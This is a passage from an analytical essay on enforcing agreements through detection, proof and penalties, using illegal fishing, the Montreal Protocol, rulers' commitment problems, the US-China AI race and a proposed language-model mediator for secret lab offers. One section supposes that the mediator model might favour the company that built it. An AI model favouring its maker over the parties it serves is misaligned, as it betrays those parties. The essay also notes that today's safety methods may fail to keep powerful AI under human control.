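Once fleets have accepted a quota, or AI developers have promised to slow down, the agreement has to be enforced. Obadia (2026), in the thesis behind ARIA's programme, counts enforcement among the costs that AI is collapsing, and imagines agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf". But enforcement takes more than verification. Somebody has to detect a breach, prove it to people who weren't watching, and then penalise it.

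A selfish person keeps a promise if

d × p × F > g

where d is the chance that someone detects a breach, p is the chance of proving it once detected, F is the average penalty for a proven breach, and g is the gain from cheating. Suppose a skipper can gain €20,000 by fishing in a closed area. The average penalty is €15,000, counting the cases in which nobody bothers to collect it.

| Enforcement | Chance of detection | Chance of proof | Expected penalty |
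|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | 30% | 50% | €2,250 |
| Satellites added | 90% | 50% | €6,750 |
| Satellites and better evidence | 90% | 90% | €12,150 |
| Perfect detection and proof | 100% | 100% | €15,000 |

The skipper goes fishing in every row of the table. AI can raise d and p towards 1, but F depends mostly on who has the power to punish and whether they want to use it.

### Finding the boats

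Many large vessels broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone can follow the signals online. Skippers who fish illegally often switch the transmitter off or fake their position. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for boats that can't be tracked through these signals. They used satellite images from 2017 to 2021, mainly radar, which can detect ships at night and through cloud. Neural networks detected the vessels and identified which were fishing boats, with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers then compared the results with 53 billion positions from the radio signals.

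Researchers found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. From 2017 to 2019, the world's busiest fishing ground was a previously unmapped area off the west of the Korean Peninsula. Fishing there peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters. Fishing fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic.

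An untracked boat may be operating legally. The rules on which vessels must broadcast vary by country, vessel size and activity, and satellites miss some signals because of poor reception. Paolo and colleagues detected more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, but some kinds of fishing are allowed in much of the park.

A radar image is also weak evidence against any particular boat, since it gives a position and a rough length but no name, flag or licence. Even when two satellites were working, they passed over a typical stretch of coast only about once every six days. A coastguard can use the images to decide where to send a patrol, but will often need the patrol to prove anything.

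### From a satellite image to a fine

Cheaper detection has led to some enforcement. According to the Global Seafood Alliance, the US Coast Guard has boarded more vessels and discovered more violations by planning patrols with data from Global Fishing Watch, where Paolo works.

Spain has made it an offence for its fishing vessels to switch off their public trackers without cause, so the authorities don't have to prove what a boat caught while its tracker was off. Marine Industry News' *Dark fleet of industrial fishing undetectable by authorities* reports fines of up to €60,000 for Spanish boats that did this repeatedly. The boats had apparently been fishing near Argentine waters between 2018 and 2021. The rule only works for boats that answer to a government willing to fine them, and owners can register a boat in another country.

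Indonesia has gone much further, seizing foreign boats and sinking some of them. Its Task Force 115 brings the navy, the fisheries ministry, the police and prosecutors under a single command. *From Enforcement to Resilience* (Handrisal, Armawi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 people about the task force's work in the North Natuna Sea, most of them from the agencies involved. Foreign fishing declined while patrols were intense, but the decline was temporary and depended on budgets and on how much politicians cared. Officials also said incursions often coincided with diplomatic tension, and a fine may not deter a skipper whose own government wants the boat there.

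Two papers published in *Science* in 2025 seem to disagree about whether fishing boats stay out of protected areas. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues) reports industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Whether boats were present depended more on an area's size and remoteness than on how strict its rules were. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* reports an average of one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in the strictest areas, one-ninth of the average in unprotected national waters.

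Both figures can be right, because an area counts towards the 47% whether it had one boat or a hundred, and the first paper also covers areas with looser rules. Neither figure measures enforcement very well, because governments often strictly protect areas where few people wanted to fish anyway.

Satellites cover well-policed and badly policed seas alike. Most African coastal countries ban industrial vessels from a strip of water near the shore, but radar data suggest that the ban deters them in only 6 of 20 countries. According to Mongabay's *The ocean's enforcement gap* (2026), many governments do little with what they can now see because patrol boats are expensive, court cases drag on, and a fisheries agency that acts may have to confront powerful people at home. Global Fishing Watch's *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* describes the organization's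 tools as decision support for governments. None of these sources gives the share of detections that end in a penalty, which would be the most useful figure to have.

The mackerel states don't even have much of a detection problem, since they set their excessive quotas openly.

### How the Montreal Protocol got countries to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of governments making an environmental agreement hold without a higher authority to enforce it. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were used in fridges, aerosol cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and use of the chemicals it originally covered has fallen by about 99%. Three things changed the incentive to join.

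The first was the arrival of substitutes, which let chemical companies replace CFCs in most uses at a modest cost. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth more than a hundred times what it cost, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Phasing out CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had done it, so the largest users hardly faced a dilemma.

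Other countries had less to gain, and could have profited by making CFCs for everyone else. So members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as fridges. A country then does better by joining if

b + t × n > c

where b is what it gains from its own phase-out, c is what the phase-out costs, n is the number of members and t is what it loses for each member that won't trade with it. Suppose c is 10, b is 4 and t is 0.1. With no members, the country stays out. Once there are more than 60, it joins, and so makes joining more attractive for the next country. The trade restrictions turned a dilemma into a coordination game.

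The threat was believable because members lost little by carrying it out. Their own manufacturers were switching to other chemicals and were glad not to compete with cheap CFC fridges. A threat to start using CFCs again would have been much less believable, because carrying it out would have harmed the countries that made it. The treaty also took effect only when at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to start alone.

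Payments persuaded poorer countries to join. China and India expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first fridge, and saw no reason to pay extra for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 members set up a fund to cover the additional cost of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also got ten more years to comply. In the example, a payment of 5 halves the cost of joining, so the country joins once there are more than 10 members, instead of more than 60.

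A later breach involved all three tasks. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been close to stopping, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan then helped other scientists trace much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists could detect the breach and largely prove it, but only the Chinese government could raid the factories. It cracked down, and emissions soon fell. China had substitutes for CFC-11 and a lot of standing to lose, so it probably had more reason to act than a government asked to close its coal mines.

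### Why climate treaties have no equivalent

Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as the kind of enforcement that climate treaties need when nobody knows where the tipping point is. But the protocol is hard to copy for climate, because fossil fuels are part of nearly everything.

A few companies made CFCs, and members could list the products that contained them. But almost every traded good takes some fossil fuel to make or move, so a ban on trade with countries outside a climate treaty would stop a large part of world trade. It would hurt members so much that outsiders might not believe the threat. Solar power is a cheap substitute for coal in many places, but cement and long flights have no comparable substitute yet. The payments would also have to be far larger. The Montreal fund has spent a few billion dollars in over three decades, while countries at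 the 2024 climate talks set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which many poorer countries called inadequate.

The European Union has a partial equivalent. Since January 2026 it has put a carbon charge on imports of some goods, including steel, cement and fertiliser. AI could help with detection and proof by estimating how much carbon was emitted in making each shipment and checking the exporter's figures. Cheaper estimates would let the charge cover more goods, but the EU would still have to be willing to risk a trade war over them.

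One part of the climate problem does fit the Montreal pattern. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to phase those down too. They had substitutes and the fund, and they agreed to ban trade with outsiders from 2033.

### Rulers who can't bind themselves

Krier concedes that his bargaining agents would have trouble making a government keep its promises. Daron Acemoglu explained why in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). If the Coase theorem held in politics, a ruler and the citizens would always agree on the policies that create the most wealth and then divide the gains. Acemoglu argued that they often can't, because no higher authority can make whoever holds power keep the bargain.

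Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the ruler takes 40. A reform would raise output to 150, but the ruler would lose power. The citizens could offer the ruler 50 a year to step down. The ruler would gain 10 and the citizens, left with 100 instead of 60, would gain 40. But once the ruler has stepped down, the citizens control the state and can stop paying. The ruler could instead stay in power and promise lower taxes, so that people invest more. After they have invested, though, the ruler can raise taxes again. Each side can foresee that the other could break its promise, so they make neither deal and the country stays poor.

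Better detection doesn't solve this, since a ruler would notice anyway if the pension stopped arriving. Krier's automated audits could help when the breach is hidden, such as when officials quietly steer contracts to friends. They could also help citizens act together. Protesting against a government is like a stag hunt because it is dangerous alone and much safer in a crowd. If everyone trusts an audit's finding and knows that the others have seen it, people may be confident enough to turn up. The protest would be a real penalty for the government, though citizens would be the ones imposing it.

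An automatic contract could pay the former ruler without anyone's permission, but only from money that the citizens had already handed over. To match the 40 a year that the ruler has now, they would have to deposit 800 at 5% interest, which is eight years of the country's entire output. A contract can't take next year's taxes if the people who collect them refuse to hand them over. The AI agents that Tewolde and colleagues tested kept their contracts partly because the experimenters' software could take the payments.

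Someone also has to control the auditing system. If the government can change the software, choose the data or cut off the power, it can get around the audit. But if nobody can change the software, nobody can correct its mistakes. A court or parliament could run the system, but that works best in countries where the government already obeys courts and parliaments. Ostrom's finding that monitors do better when they answer to users applies here, but governments are well placed to prevent that accountability.

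More capable AI could even make the problem worse. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse an order. A ruler who can replace them with obedient machines has one less reason to keep a promise.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Restraint among AI developers is a hard test of whether AI can make agreements hold, because the parties include rival companies and rival states. By September 2026 the heads of competing AI companies were calling for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns, however, that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

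People disagree about which game the states are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from a simple nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them when its rival doesn't can take 2 from the rival. These are the payoffs to one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2 |
| Build | +1 | −1 |

Building is better by 1 in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the weapon is an AI system that its makers may fail to control, and that a race carries an expected loss of L for both countries, whether one of them races or both do. With L at 2, the payoffs become:

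| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −4 |
| Race | −1 | −3 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than 1/L. That chance has to be above 50% when L is 2, but only above 10% when L is 10. If L is 1 or less, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

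Much of the dispute is about how dangerous a race would be compared with what the winner would get. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also see a stag hunt, in which part of the reward for cooperating is avoiding mistakes, such as a military escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other.

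By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even if they know the danger is high, because everyone shares the catastrophe and only the winner gets the prize. That argument fits the right-hand column of the second table, where racing is still better by 1 however large L is, but not the left-hand column, where a country that is confident of its rival's restraint gains nothing by racing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. If that prize were large enough, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again.

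A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two sides are in the race. A country that is far ahead is more likely to win, so it has less reason to stop.

If the game is a stag hunt, detection and proof could solve most of the problem, since each side lacks confidence that the other is holding back. Martin and Kelly address both in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), arguing that governments can constrain AI development in ways that inspectors can verify and independently audit. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither side has to rely on trust. Checking would be harder than at sea, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers'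 questions.

In a prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to impose a penalty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress unless both agree to slow down. In the example, a penalty has the same effect as a larger L. If L is 0.5, a penalty of 1.5 on a country that races alone produces the same stag hunt as an L of 2.

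The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol had a similar effect, but a large group of countries imposed them. Here the United States would impose the penalty alone, and it is also China's main rival. China would need reason to believe that the United States would stop throttling once China had slowed down. This is close to the ruler's problem with the pension, because no authority could hold the United States to its side of the deal.

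### Secret offers between laboratories

Companies face an earlier difficulty, which is that it can be costly even to ask. A laboratory that says it could live with a six-month pause reveals something about its plans, and its rivals can use that even if the talks fail. One proposal, which is so far only a sketch, would have a language model carry the offers:

1. The laboratories inspect and approve the mediator's code and instructions.
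2. Each sends an encrypted offer with conditions, for example that it will pause for up to six months if at least two others do the same.
3. The model reads the offers inside a secure chip that is meant to hide them even from the computer's owner. The chip also produces evidence of which code it ran.
4. If some set of terms would suit everyone, the model announces them. If not, it announces only that there is no deal, and the system deletes the offers.

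An ordinary program could compare numbers in secret. A language model could also handle an offer that makes an exception for safety research, and suggest a definition of safety research that everyone might accept.

This would help laboratories find a deal, which comes before any of the three tasks. The proposal relies on separate inspections and penalties for enforcement. In a suggested extension, laboratories would keep sending the mediator confidential progress reports, and the mediator would announce whether every laboratory was complying. That would help with detection and proof, as long as the reports were complete. Software can confirm that a report about one data centre is genuine, but not that the company has no others.

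Secrecy also doesn't make the offers honest. A laboratory can overstate what it needs in return for a pause, just as the seller of the bicycle overstates its value. If it could submit as many offers as it liked, it could work out a rival's limit from the answers. Researchers have also extracted secrets from the secure chips by exploiting flaws in them. The most capable language models come from the companies that would be bargaining, so somebody would have to make sure that the mediator didn't favour its maker. An older or simpler model from outside the group might be a better choice, even if it drafted worse compromises.

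Competition law could be an obstacle too. Rivals who secretly agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel, even when the delay is good for the public, so governments might have to approve the agreement first.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, which Britain wants to secure during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the four parts it would have. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

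Incident reports and independent checks can detect a breach, and the checks could also help prove one. Britain is offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which would be useful to governments without their own experts. But the announcement includes no penalty for a country or company that breaks the agreement, and no payment or trade advantage for one that joins. A developer caught hiding an incident would lose its reputation, but perhaps nothing else unless national laws added a fine.

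Even detection is more limited for AI than for fishing. Inspectors who find a boat in a closed area know that it shouldn't be there. Inspectors at an AI company can check whether it ran the tests it promised to run, but not necessarily whether people could still control the system afterwards. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute says that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. More capable AI might help, because the problem is partly a lack of knowledge.

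The G20 includes the United States and China, so the Compact could at least give them a common list of things to report. Getting them to accept penalties will be harder. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. In the arms race example, a crisis would raise governments' estimate of L. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, two years before the Montreal Protocol, may have similarly raised their estimate of the harm from CFCs.
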